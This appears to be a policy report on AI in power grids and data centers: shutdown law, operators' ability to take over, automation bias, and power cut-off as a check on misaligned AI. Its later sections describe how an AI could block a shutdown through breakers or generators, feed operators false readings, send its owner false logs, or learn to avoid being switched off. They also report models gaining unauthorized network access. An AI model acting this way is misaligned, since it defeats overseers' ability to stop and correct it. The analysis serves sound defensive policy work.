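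The first major decision under the law was stricter about equipment. On July 23, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm that had about the same capacity and already hosted one data center. The new one must be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable. Crusoe, the developer, and Ensign, the planned operator, argued that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate. The commission disagreed because running the second data center while the first was off would defeat the purpose of freeing the wind farm's power for the grid.

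Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, said that such a project now essentially needs full backup capacity, but cautioned that this was an untested assumption. If Talley is right, a side effect of the rule is that the more often a grid operator is allowed to disconnect data centers, the more their owners will spend on backup power and the less a disconnection will affect the servers.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has written the implementing rules in stages. Its *16 TAC §25.205*, published in April 2026, covers data centers beside existing power plants. In July the commission voted 5–0 to require data centers and other large computing loads to stay connected through disturbances like the one in Virginia. Technology companies say this could cost them billions of dollars (Webb 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). The general connection standards followed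 on September 18. The commission dropped a non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). By then the governor had paused new data center connections while the state audited ERCOT's queue of requests, which had reached 474 GW.

Some data centers will have no grid connection, so the utility will have no breaker to open. ERCOT told Utility Dive that such facilities would generally fall outside its connection process, though they may still have to register with the commission.

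### Federal orders and standards

The US government has also turned to data centers' backup power to relieve the grid without requiring them to shut down servers. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told data centers on the East Coast to run their backup generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order authorized a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*).

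Federal standards are moving toward keeping data centers connected. On July 16, 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable reliability standards for computing loads and submit the first set by December 31, 2026. PJM expects requirements for staying connected through dips in voltage and frequency to follow in 2027. Those requirements would address automatic disconnections like the ones in Virginia, but would not necessarily prevent a utility from disconnecting a site on purpose.

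### No power to disconnect a dangerous AI

Each emergency power in Senate Bill 6 depends on the condition of the grid, so a dangerous AI system would not trigger any of them while electricity was plentiful. Texas utilities could physically cut off the system's data center with the equipment they install for load shedding, but the law does not authorize them to use it to stop a dangerous AI system. The federal orders also concerned power shortages.

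Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for the United States as a whole in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper. They find that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut its electricity. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. The researchers present their paper as a diagnosis and acknowledge several uncertainties, so a court or an agency might yet find authority in an existing law. Until then, a utility that opened the breaker would be taking a considerable legal risk.

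The new powers lawmakers have proposed mostly apply to AI companies rather than the power supply. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order an AI company to do so in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The article mentions no role for utilities. The bill had not passed by late November 2026, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

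Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. What it would turn off is especially important because an order to "shut down a data center" could mean opening the utility's breaker, which leaves the generators running, or stopping everything on site, including other customers' work.

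British proposals target data centers more directly. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed "last-resort powers" for a government minister to order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as AI that poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which would include shutting down data centers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

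TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records an earlier amendment to the same bill, proposed in February, to let ministers order regulated organizations to remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities for national security. The amendment did not mention AI, but its wording could cover a data center's generators as well as its servers.

Sobel's amendment would allow regulations to give the minister the power to order a data center to shut down. Even after Parliament passed the amendment, the government would have to write those regulations before anyone could order a shutdown.

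## Whether human operators can still take over

A minister's shutdown order, or a shift operator's decision to reject an AI's setting, has no physical effect until somebody carries it out. That person needs four things:

- *Authority*, the right to act without asking permission first.
- *Working equipment* that does not depend on the system they are overriding.
- *Knowledge* of what the grid or the plant is doing.
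- *Practiced skill* in running it without the automation.

An override can fail if the operator lacks authority, working equipment, or accurate information about the grid. For example, an operator who has the authority to open a working breaker will not do so while the screen wrongly shows a healthy grid.

The North American blackout of 2003, the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 each tested some of these needs. AI caused none of these events, but they are useful evidence because people had to manage each one without automation or information they normally relied on.

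### Who may order load cut

In North America, NERC's standard on operator credentials, PER-003, requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education, which includes simulations. Someone without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk, who remains ultimately responsible.

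Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to keep their area reliable by acting themselves or instructing others. Power plants and local utilities must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. EOP-011, the standard on emergencies, also requires operators to have a plan for cutting load manually, fast enough to help. The operator on shift can therefore cut power to a district in a grid emergency without waiting for approval from a manager or a court.

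Deciding to cut load is hard for operators because the harm is certain and visible, while nobody sees the blackout it prevents. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut load under approved guidelines. AI advice could add to the pressure not to act. NERC's white paper and PJM's stated policy both leave decisions with the operator, but an operator who disconnects 100,000 homes against the software's recommendation will have more to explain than one who followed it.

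NERC's certificate covers operators in grid control rooms but not the staff who run a data center's cooling. Google's operators can leave AI mode at any time because the company designed the system that way, and no NERC rule would stop it from changing the design.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act also regulates the software, treating AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in the supply of electricity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the reason that their failure could endanger lives on a large scale.

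The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, performance or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

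The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so it has considerable influence over how the system is classified. A company could present a learned dispatch model as a way to save fuel. Regulators would then have to show that the model's failure would endanger health and safety, and the company could reply that relays would disconnect an overloaded line before anyone got hurt.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity, alongside draft guidelines. A system that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. Demand forecasts, warnings of possible outages, and assistants that make recommendations based on predicted consumption do not count as high-risk.

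Forecasts of the gap between supply and demand over the next 15 minutes are also outside the high-risk category. The Commission accepts that a wrong forecast could mislead people inside and outside the company and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link between the software and the harm. That finding fits poorly with how control rooms work, because a forecast can determine how much reserve is available when a plant fails.

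Two of the examples are hard to tell apart. Besides the high-risk anomaly detector, the Commission lists one whose findings a human operator checks. It puts this detector outside the category because it only enriches the operator's decision. But a system that supports decisions on grid stability also passes its findings to an operator. A utility could reasonably argue for either classification, at least until the Commission clarifies the examples. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

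Providers of systems that do qualify must design them for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the full text of this duty, which covers some of the four needs more fully than others.

| Need | What the people overseeing the system must be able to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether their employer will support them |
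| Equipment | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | What a safe state is for software that balances a running grid |
| Knowledge | Understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Whether being aware of that tendency reduces it |
| Skill | Nothing specific | How often they should practice working without the system |

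Article 26 of the Act separately requires the company using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This helps with skill, but the article does not specify how much practice they must have.

A safe state is harder to define for dispatch than for cooling. When a cooling controller stops, the old rule-based controls can take over. If dispatch software stops, power plants hold their last setpoints while demand keeps changing, so stopping it is safe only if an operator or another system starts dispatching within minutes.

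Regulators will also need a way to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which take few resources but may miss the problem, with experiments on human overseers, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but only a test can show whether an operator would press it in time.

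None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* report. Under the transitional rules in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally covers a high-risk system already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installs a learned model before that date and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for years without meeting the oversight requirements.

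### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled without alerting the operators. They kept watching their screens and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

The servers running the alarms then failed too, and some screens took up to a minute to refresh. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic notices and restarted the servers, but they did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major transmission lines sagged into trees and tripped. Neighboring companies called to report signs of trouble, but the operators discounted the reports because their own system showed none.

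According to the task force, the operators did not realize that the alarms had failed until about 3:42 p.m., 88 minutes after the failure. At 4:06 p.m. another major line tripped, and the failures began to spread too quickly for anyone to stop. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The task force's simulations suggested that cutting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped could have prevented the wider collapse. That is 2.4% of the roughly 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually interrupted. FirstEnergy's operators did not know enough at the time to justify the cut.

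MISO, which oversaw reliability in the area and should have caught the problem, was also working with bad information. One of its analysts had turned off the automatic trigger for its state estimator to fix an error and forgotten to turn it back on.

The software that failed was ordinary, and its supplier needed weeks to find the fault, a rare timing error in which two processes interfered with each other's data. A learned model that screens failures or ranks alarms can also leave operators unaware of a dangerous event, without crashing, by giving the event a low score. Engineers can guard against a stalled program by sending it a test alarm every minute. Testing a learned model this way requires realistic dangerous events, and a model that recognizes ten of them may still miss another.

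Operators and investigators also need to know what the software did. Most utilities could not reconstruct this, according to the expert Wilden quotes. That is one person's judgment, but a survey of energy company leaders is consistent with it. In Grant Thornton's *Energy insights* (2026), 74% said they had AI controls but that the evidence for them was fragmented, and only 17% said they were ready for an independent audit of their AI governance. Grant Thornton sells audit and consulting services, so it benefits from that finding.

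A utility that uses AI to monitor its control networks for intruders may have no record of how the tool reached its conclusions. According to a commentary in Utility Dive, the utility will then have to admit this to auditors or try to piece together an explanation afterwards, and the second option could be worse.

Recording what a system read and did is fairly easy. Even for a controller that acts every five minutes, storing the inputs, model version, output and operator's response for each decision takes little space. Explaining why the system made a decision is harder. Engineers can replay a saved decision and change one input at a time to see which inputs affected the result, but this may not reveal a reason that a person would recognize.

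### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, attackers took control of operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They opened breakers at dozens of substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, staff watched the cursor move across the screen and could not stop it.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by Lee, Assante and Conway, reports that the attackers also tried to hinder recovery. They overwrote the software in devices that connected substations to the control centers, so that operators could not close the breakers remotely even after regaining their computers. They wiped hard drives, interfered with backup power supplies, and flooded a call center with calls so that customers could not report outages.

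Crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual operation and closed the breakers. Customers had power again within about six hours. The companies then ran parts of their networks manually for a long time while they replaced the damaged devices.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid took away the staff's remote controls but not their authority. They still had breakers that could be operated locally and people who knew how to use them. In *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (Wired, 2016), Kim Zetter pointed out that many American grid control systems lacked comparable manual backup, so recovery there could be harder. Newer equipment does not necessarily make it easier for operators to take over.

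The number of crews also matters. If a utility has to visit 50 substations and each visit takes 45 minutes including the drive, ten crews would finish in 3 hours 45 minutes, but three would need almost 13 hours. A utility that cuts field staff because remote switching works well will not see this delay until remote switching fails.

In 2017, US federal regulators, NERC and its regional bodies published a joint review of how companies that volunteered to take part would restart their grids without their central monitoring and control software. The companies expected to manage it, but more slowly and with more people in the field. The review relied on plans and interviews, so it is weaker evidence than the experience in Ukraine, where crews restored power without such software. The reviewers recommended drills in which the software is unavailable.

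### Restarting Spain and Portugal

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025. In its factual report, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributed the collapse to a cascade in which plants disconnected and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The cascade took seconds, too little time for people to intervene. Restoring power in Spain took until about 4 a.m. the next day.

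A grid that has lost all power is difficult to restart because most power plants need electricity to run their own pumps and controls. Operators restart it with power from a neighboring grid or from the few plants, called black-start plants, that can start without outside power. In this case they used both. A line from France was live again at 12:44 p.m., and the link from Morocco at 1:04 p.m. In Portugal, two black-start plants did not start until 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., after earlier attempts had failed. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m.

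From each starting point, operators energize a line, start another plant and reconnect some customers, then repeat. The blocks of customers have to be small. Take an isolated 100 MW hydroelectric plant with an inertia constant of 3 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, and suppose an operator connects 10 MW of customers at once. By the formula for a lost power plant, the frequency starts to fall at

$$\frac{10 \times 50}{2 \times 3 \times 100} \approx 0.83\ \text{Hz per second}$$

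On a 60 GW grid, a 10 MW load would be too small to notice. After a long outage, customers can draw more power than usual because refrigerators and heaters that normally run at different times all start together. An operator restoring a small island of the grid may expect 10 MW of load and get 15 MW, and the island may collapse again. Operators also have to match the frequency and voltage of neighboring islands before joining them.

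The Iberian restoration shows that people at the grid operators and power plants could still rebuild a system serving tens of millions of customers within a day. They had help from two neighboring grids, and the governors and relays worked as usual. The failed starts in Portugal show that backup equipment may not work on the first attempt, even when staff know the procedure.

Years of operating records may not include a single grid restart, so models trained on them would not help much with one. A utility that had come to depend on these models in daily operation would have to rely on its staff to restart the grid, using skills they had not needed for years.

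### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who mostly watch the automation and take over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both of these tasks.

People cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Bainbridge therefore expected designers to add alarms, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. FirstEnergy's operators faced this problem 20 years later, when their alarms failed.

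Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so even an experienced operator may lose it after years of only monitoring. Taking over also requires knowing the plant's current state, which operators learn by controlling it. Bainbridge mentions process operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who takes over when automation fails doesn't have that time.

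The first generation of supervisors may cope well when they have to take over, because they learned the job by doing it manually. Their successors lack that experience, so a company can automate successfully for 15 years and find out only after the first generation retires that its staff can no longer run the system manually.

Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in operator training. Operators get practice at taking over when the system fails, so a system that fails half as often gives them half as much practice. If a control system failed once in five years and five teams shared the shifts, each team would face a failure about once in 25 years, and many operators would go a whole career without one.

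The argument applies equally to fixed automation and learned models, but a learned model may also take over judgments that people still make under fixed automation, such as which forecast to trust.

### Students, pilots and doctors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. It leads people to miss problems that the computer did not point out, and to follow its advice when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong.

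Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) compared 80 students in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and the others with only their instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although their instruments were correct and they knew the instruments were reliable.

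Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found evidence for Bainbridge's point about reliability. They asked 24 volunteers to supervise an automated system while doing other tasks. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They seem to have learned to stop checking when the system performed steadily.

Professionals have more training and more to lose than students in a laboratory, but wrong computer advice can mislead them too. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of automation bias, mostly from medicine, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This effect is much smaller than the one found in students. If a doctor would make a mistake in 20% of hard cases unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

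Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at handling its failures. The loss was greatest when the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. For a control room, this suggests more caution with tools that recommend a dispatch change than with tools that only summarize alarms, even if neither can operate a breaker.

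The evidence for skill loss is stronger for some tasks than for others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation step by step. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing an instrument failure.

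This finding partly corrects Bainbridge, who expected manual control to suffer too. Grid operators may relearn fairly easily how to close a breaker by hand, but they could lose the ability to work out what state the grid is in without an estimator or a ranked list of alarms.

More recently, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced a learned AI model to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study covered only a few months before and after the introduction, and because it was observational, a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that skill can fade in months, well before a generation of staff retires.

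None of these participants ran a power grid. Control room experiments exist, but they have often tested something other than taking over from a failed controller. Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), for example, divided participants into three groups to compare ways of displaying voltages. Color maps helped people notice problems faster when many voltages were low at once, which is useful evidence about knowledge.

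The most relevant experiment would have certified operators work with a learned assistant for several months and then face a subtle mistake by it. Sample size would be a problem, because a control room may have only a few dozen operators, who are needed on shift. Suppose 12 operators take part and all 12 catch the mistake. The result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%, since

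$$(1-0.22)^{12} \approx 0.05$$

which means that even with such a rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To bring the limit down to 5%, about 60 operators would have to take the test and all of them would have to pass. Several grid operators could pool their results, provided they used the same scenarios.

### Practice on a simulator

Grid companies address Bainbridge's concern by having operators practice simulated emergencies. NERC's training standard, PER-005, requires the organizations responsible for the most critical parts of the grid to give their operators emergency training on a simulator or similar technology. Its restoration standard, EOP-005, requires yearly training in restarting the grid. Field crews with special tasks in a restart need at least two hours of training every two years, which seems too little for work that could determine whether power is restored.

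The simulator reply is strong. The team in the calculation above met one real failure in 25 years, but two simulated failures a year would give it 50 over the same period. An instructor can also repeat the hard parts, stop to explain a mistake, and rehearse events that would be too risky to stage on a live grid. Bainbridge also recommended simulator practice, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of.

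Predictable practice can make people look more skilled than they are, because some of their performance comes from knowing what to expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies that pilots routinely train for, such as an engine failure at takeoff. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were slower and varied more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

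Varied practice seems to help. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots to handle faults, half of them with scenarios that varied and came in an unpredictable order. In a later surprise test, that half applied what they had learned better than the other half. The sample was small, but control rooms could easily adopt the method. Instructors can have a simulated AI assistant give good advice for most of a session and then make one plausible mistake, without announcing which day it will happen.

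Operators can also practice on the real system. An operator could plan one shift a month with the old forecast and alarm list instead of the learned tools, while a colleague watches the AI's output as a safety check. For cooling, alternating between the AI and the old rules, as the BCOOLER team did for its measurements, would keep staff familiar with both. This practice would use a little more electricity and be less convenient, which makes it easy to cancel when budgets are tight, so a regulator may have to require it.

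### New York's inventory

Few regulators know which of these tools utilities use, let alone whether staff could work without them. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to list their AI uses, with the first lists due by November 16.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports the commission's concern that utilities' growing use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. The order, as quoted by Utility Dive, lists weaknesses including invented output, bias, lack of transparency, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system can work well in familiar conditions and fail abruptly outside them. The commission warned that these could make the state's infrastructure less safe and reliable.

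Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. They must state what type of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, and update their reports twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a kind of threat that did not exist a few years ago. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers.

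Most of the uses known so far don't involve operating breakers. The order mentions predicting outages and electricity use, finding room on the grid for large customers, and analyzing drone images of vegetation near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. If the lists show the same pattern, operators in New York still make the switching decisions themselves.

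Dependency can still grow in such uses. An inspector who has spent five years looking only at images an AI selected has had little practice at finding the ones it misses. A list of systems shows where utilities use AI, but not how well people would manage without it. For each system in the twice-yearly reports, the commission could also ask when staff last did the job without the AI, how long it took them, and how good the result was.

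## Whether these systems weaken power cut-off as a check on misaligned AI

Staff would most need to work without AI if the AI itself were the danger. The case for treating the power supply as a check on misaligned AI has four steps:

1. An advanced AI runs on computers, mostly in data centers.
2. Data centers need electricity.
3. People control the electricity supply.
4. People can therefore stop the AI by cutting the supply.

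The first two steps hold well for the largest systems. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the demand of large AI sites at tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and argues that infrastructure now limits AI progress more than computing does. The steps hold less well for a trained model, because running one takes far less computing than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it. A 100 MW data center can power about 800 racks of 120 kW each. If one copy of the model fits on a single such rack, it could run elsewhere on only as much power as 30 homes draw at peak, and the local utility would have no reason to notice it.

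The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the four steps leave out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) identify three: people recognize the danger in time, the danger is confined to equipment they can reach, and stopping it does not create a greater hazard. They accept that all three can hold for a model running on known hardware.

AI Impacts, a research group, makes a longer-term version of the argument. People run the power plants, replace broken parts and manufacture the chips, which last about five to seven years. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its hardware unless it had first tested its ability to do all this work. People would probably notice it practicing chip manufacture or grid repair. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might instead persuade the necessary workers to cooperate, though it would have to persuade a great many.

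Depending on people to maintain the grid gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep them alive and working, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the AI within an hour. Grid crews could keep repairing lines for years and still be unable to disconnect a particular building. The learned models now in control rooms and cooling plants don't repair lines or build transformers, so they leave this long-term dependence almost unchanged, but they might affect people's ability to cut power quickly.

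### Controlling the equipment

An AI that controlled the breakers feeding a site, or the site's generators and batteries, could block or reverse a shutdown if people had no separate way to operate that equipment. Something would also have to cause the AI to interfere.

The cooling controllers at Google, Meta and CoreWeave come closest to weakening power cut-off because they act on physical equipment without approval. But they adjust fans, pumps and water temperatures, so they could make servers overheat and shut down but couldn't restore their power after someone had cut it. The learned forecasts at ERCOT and NESO and the fault-finding tools at Enedis don't send commands to breakers.

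None of these systems meets the condition. GE Vernova's switching controller is harder to judge because the company doesn't explain what its AI does, and the published results from the Jiangsu prototype don't make clear how much authority the prototype has. Companies publish little about their control systems, so the lack of a documented case is only moderate evidence that none exists. The ordinary automation that starts a data center's backup generators is the equipment most likely today to keep the data center running after a utility cuts its power.

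A common reply is that narrow controllers have no goals about shutdown. BCOOLER, for example, does not predict whether it will be switched off, so it does not choose actions to prevent that.

That reply is convincing for BCOOLER, but it depends on how engineers train the controller. Suppose a controller earns one point for every hour it runs, and operators switch it off with a probability of 10% an hour when its settings look odd and 2% an hour when they look normal. It would run for an average of 10 hours with odd-looking settings and 50 hours with normal-looking ones. Training that rewards total points would favor the normal-looking settings, even if they were worse for the plant, and even though nobody had given the controller a goal of staying on.

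A controller could learn to avoid being switched off only if it counted rewards far enough ahead, lost them when switched off, and had data linking its settings to operators' decisions. The Tsinghua controller's training counts future rewards, but its data came from ordinary operation, so it would learn little or nothing about being switched off. Phaidra's controller keeps learning on the live plant. Its customers should ask whether the training data include the moments when operators took over, and how those moments affect the reward.

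A general-purpose AI might also gain access that nobody gave it. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to three outside companies after a vendor mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Breaking into an AI platform is very different from controlling a substation. But the attackers in Ukraine opened breakers through the operators' own computers, and an AI with similar skills could try the same at any utility with remotely controlled equipment, even one that used no AI, if it could get into the utility's systems.

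The best defense against an intruder is to have people open breakers by hand, since software cannot hold a mechanical latch shut. But operators won't send a crew if their screen wrongly shows that a remote command has opened the breaker. Utilities can guard against this by checking a separate measurement, such as the customer's meter or the current at the other end of the line. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends that energy infrastructure have physical rapid-shutdown controls that only people can operate, because people don't have to outsmart an AI if it would have to break a physical limit to escape. For a data center, those controls would have to cover the generators and batteries as well as the utility's breaker.

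### Shaping what people know

An AI that doesn't control a breaker could still influence the people who do. A developer or government has to judge whether the AI is dangerous, and a grid operator has to use different information to judge whether disconnecting its data center is safe.

A false forecast of a power shortage would give the grid operator a reason to disconnect large customers. An AI trying to keep its data center running would instead need the operator to believe that power was plentiful or that disconnection was dangerous. The second claim could be quite persuasive because sudden disconnections do disturb the grid. 404 Media reported that lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a data center disconnected from PJM's grid.

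Suppose an operator is deciding whether to disconnect a 1 GW site from a 60 GW grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds. By the same formula as for a lost power plant, the frequency would start rising at 0.125 Hz per second. With no response from governors, it would take 4 seconds to reach 60.5 Hz, where some generators disconnect. If the software gave the inertia constant as 1 second, the calculated time would fall to 1 second, which could make a manageable disconnection look too dangerous to attempt. The operator could avoid relying on that number by disconnecting the site in stages, but this would take longer.

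False information could prevent a shutdown only if people relied on a learned model's output and had no independent way to check it. Grid operators rely on learned models in places. For example, NESO's staff use a learned solar forecast when deciding how much reserve to buy. But operators can mostly check these outputs independently, because they can compare several forecasts with one another and with metered demand, and state estimators don't need machine learning.

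The condition is closer to being met at AI developers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses an AI system to monitor its other AI systems and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation makes sense because agents can act faster than people can read their logs. But if the monitoring AI misses a problem, or has the same flaw as the system it monitors, the people in charge may not learn that they have a decision to make.

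Colgan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized company adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the AI gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending its owner false logs that show nothing wrong. The utility supplying the data center couldn't expose the false logs, because its meter measures how much electricity the servers use, and that can look the same whether they are doing legitimate work or breaking into hospitals.

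### A grid that cannot do without AI

Switching off a dangerous AI becomes much harder if the power supply depends on it. This dependence protects the AI only if the grid would run badly or fail without its learned models, and if the shutdown would disable those models too. A shutdown could disable them if they run in the same data center as the dangerous AI or are versions of the same model.

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI depends on electricity and the grid is coming to depend on AI. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course as AI displaces human labor. They compare this with utilities beginning to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle with. They think precautions are much cheaper now than they will be once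 AI is built into the grid.

The claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid goes further than the evidence from control rooms. PJM and ERCOT use learned models mainly for forecasts and advice, and conventional software still calculates dispatch. NERC bans cloud services for the most important US control systems, so shutting down an AI company's data centers would not directly disable them. Google's cooling controller runs in the cloud, but its backup rules don't. No published account describes a grid that would fail without its learned models.

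Dependence can build up outside the software, though. Suppose a better solar forecast lets an operator hold 1 GW less reserve, and the owner of a 1 GW gas plant closes it because it no longer earns enough. Before the closure, the operator could have switched off the forecast and paid for more reserve. Afterwards, the extra reserve may not be available at any price. The old forecasting method would then no longer be an adequate fallback, even if it were still installed and working.

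Fixed rules remain available in governors, relays and the cooling controls at Google's sites, which is the usual reply to worries about dependence. But a fallback also needs spare capacity and people who can run it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organization can keep its legal authority and physical access to a switch while lacking a workable alternative to the system it controls. They suggest asking whether people could actually take the work back. Practice shifts without the learned tools would help a utility find out.

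#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control over society without any AI seizing it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons: people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human labor and thought to function, so they have to support people to some extent. A state that needs taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers has a reason to educate its citizens and give them rights. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases may not make up for it.

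Losses in one area can then spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future, even if each AI system did what its developers intended. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

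A power grid run by people has a similar protection, because the people who must carry out an order to cut off a city, or to keep supplying a dangerous data center, can refuse. Few people would think of this as a safeguard, because every grid so far has had it. Running a grid entirely by software would remove it, even if the software did exactly what its owners wanted.

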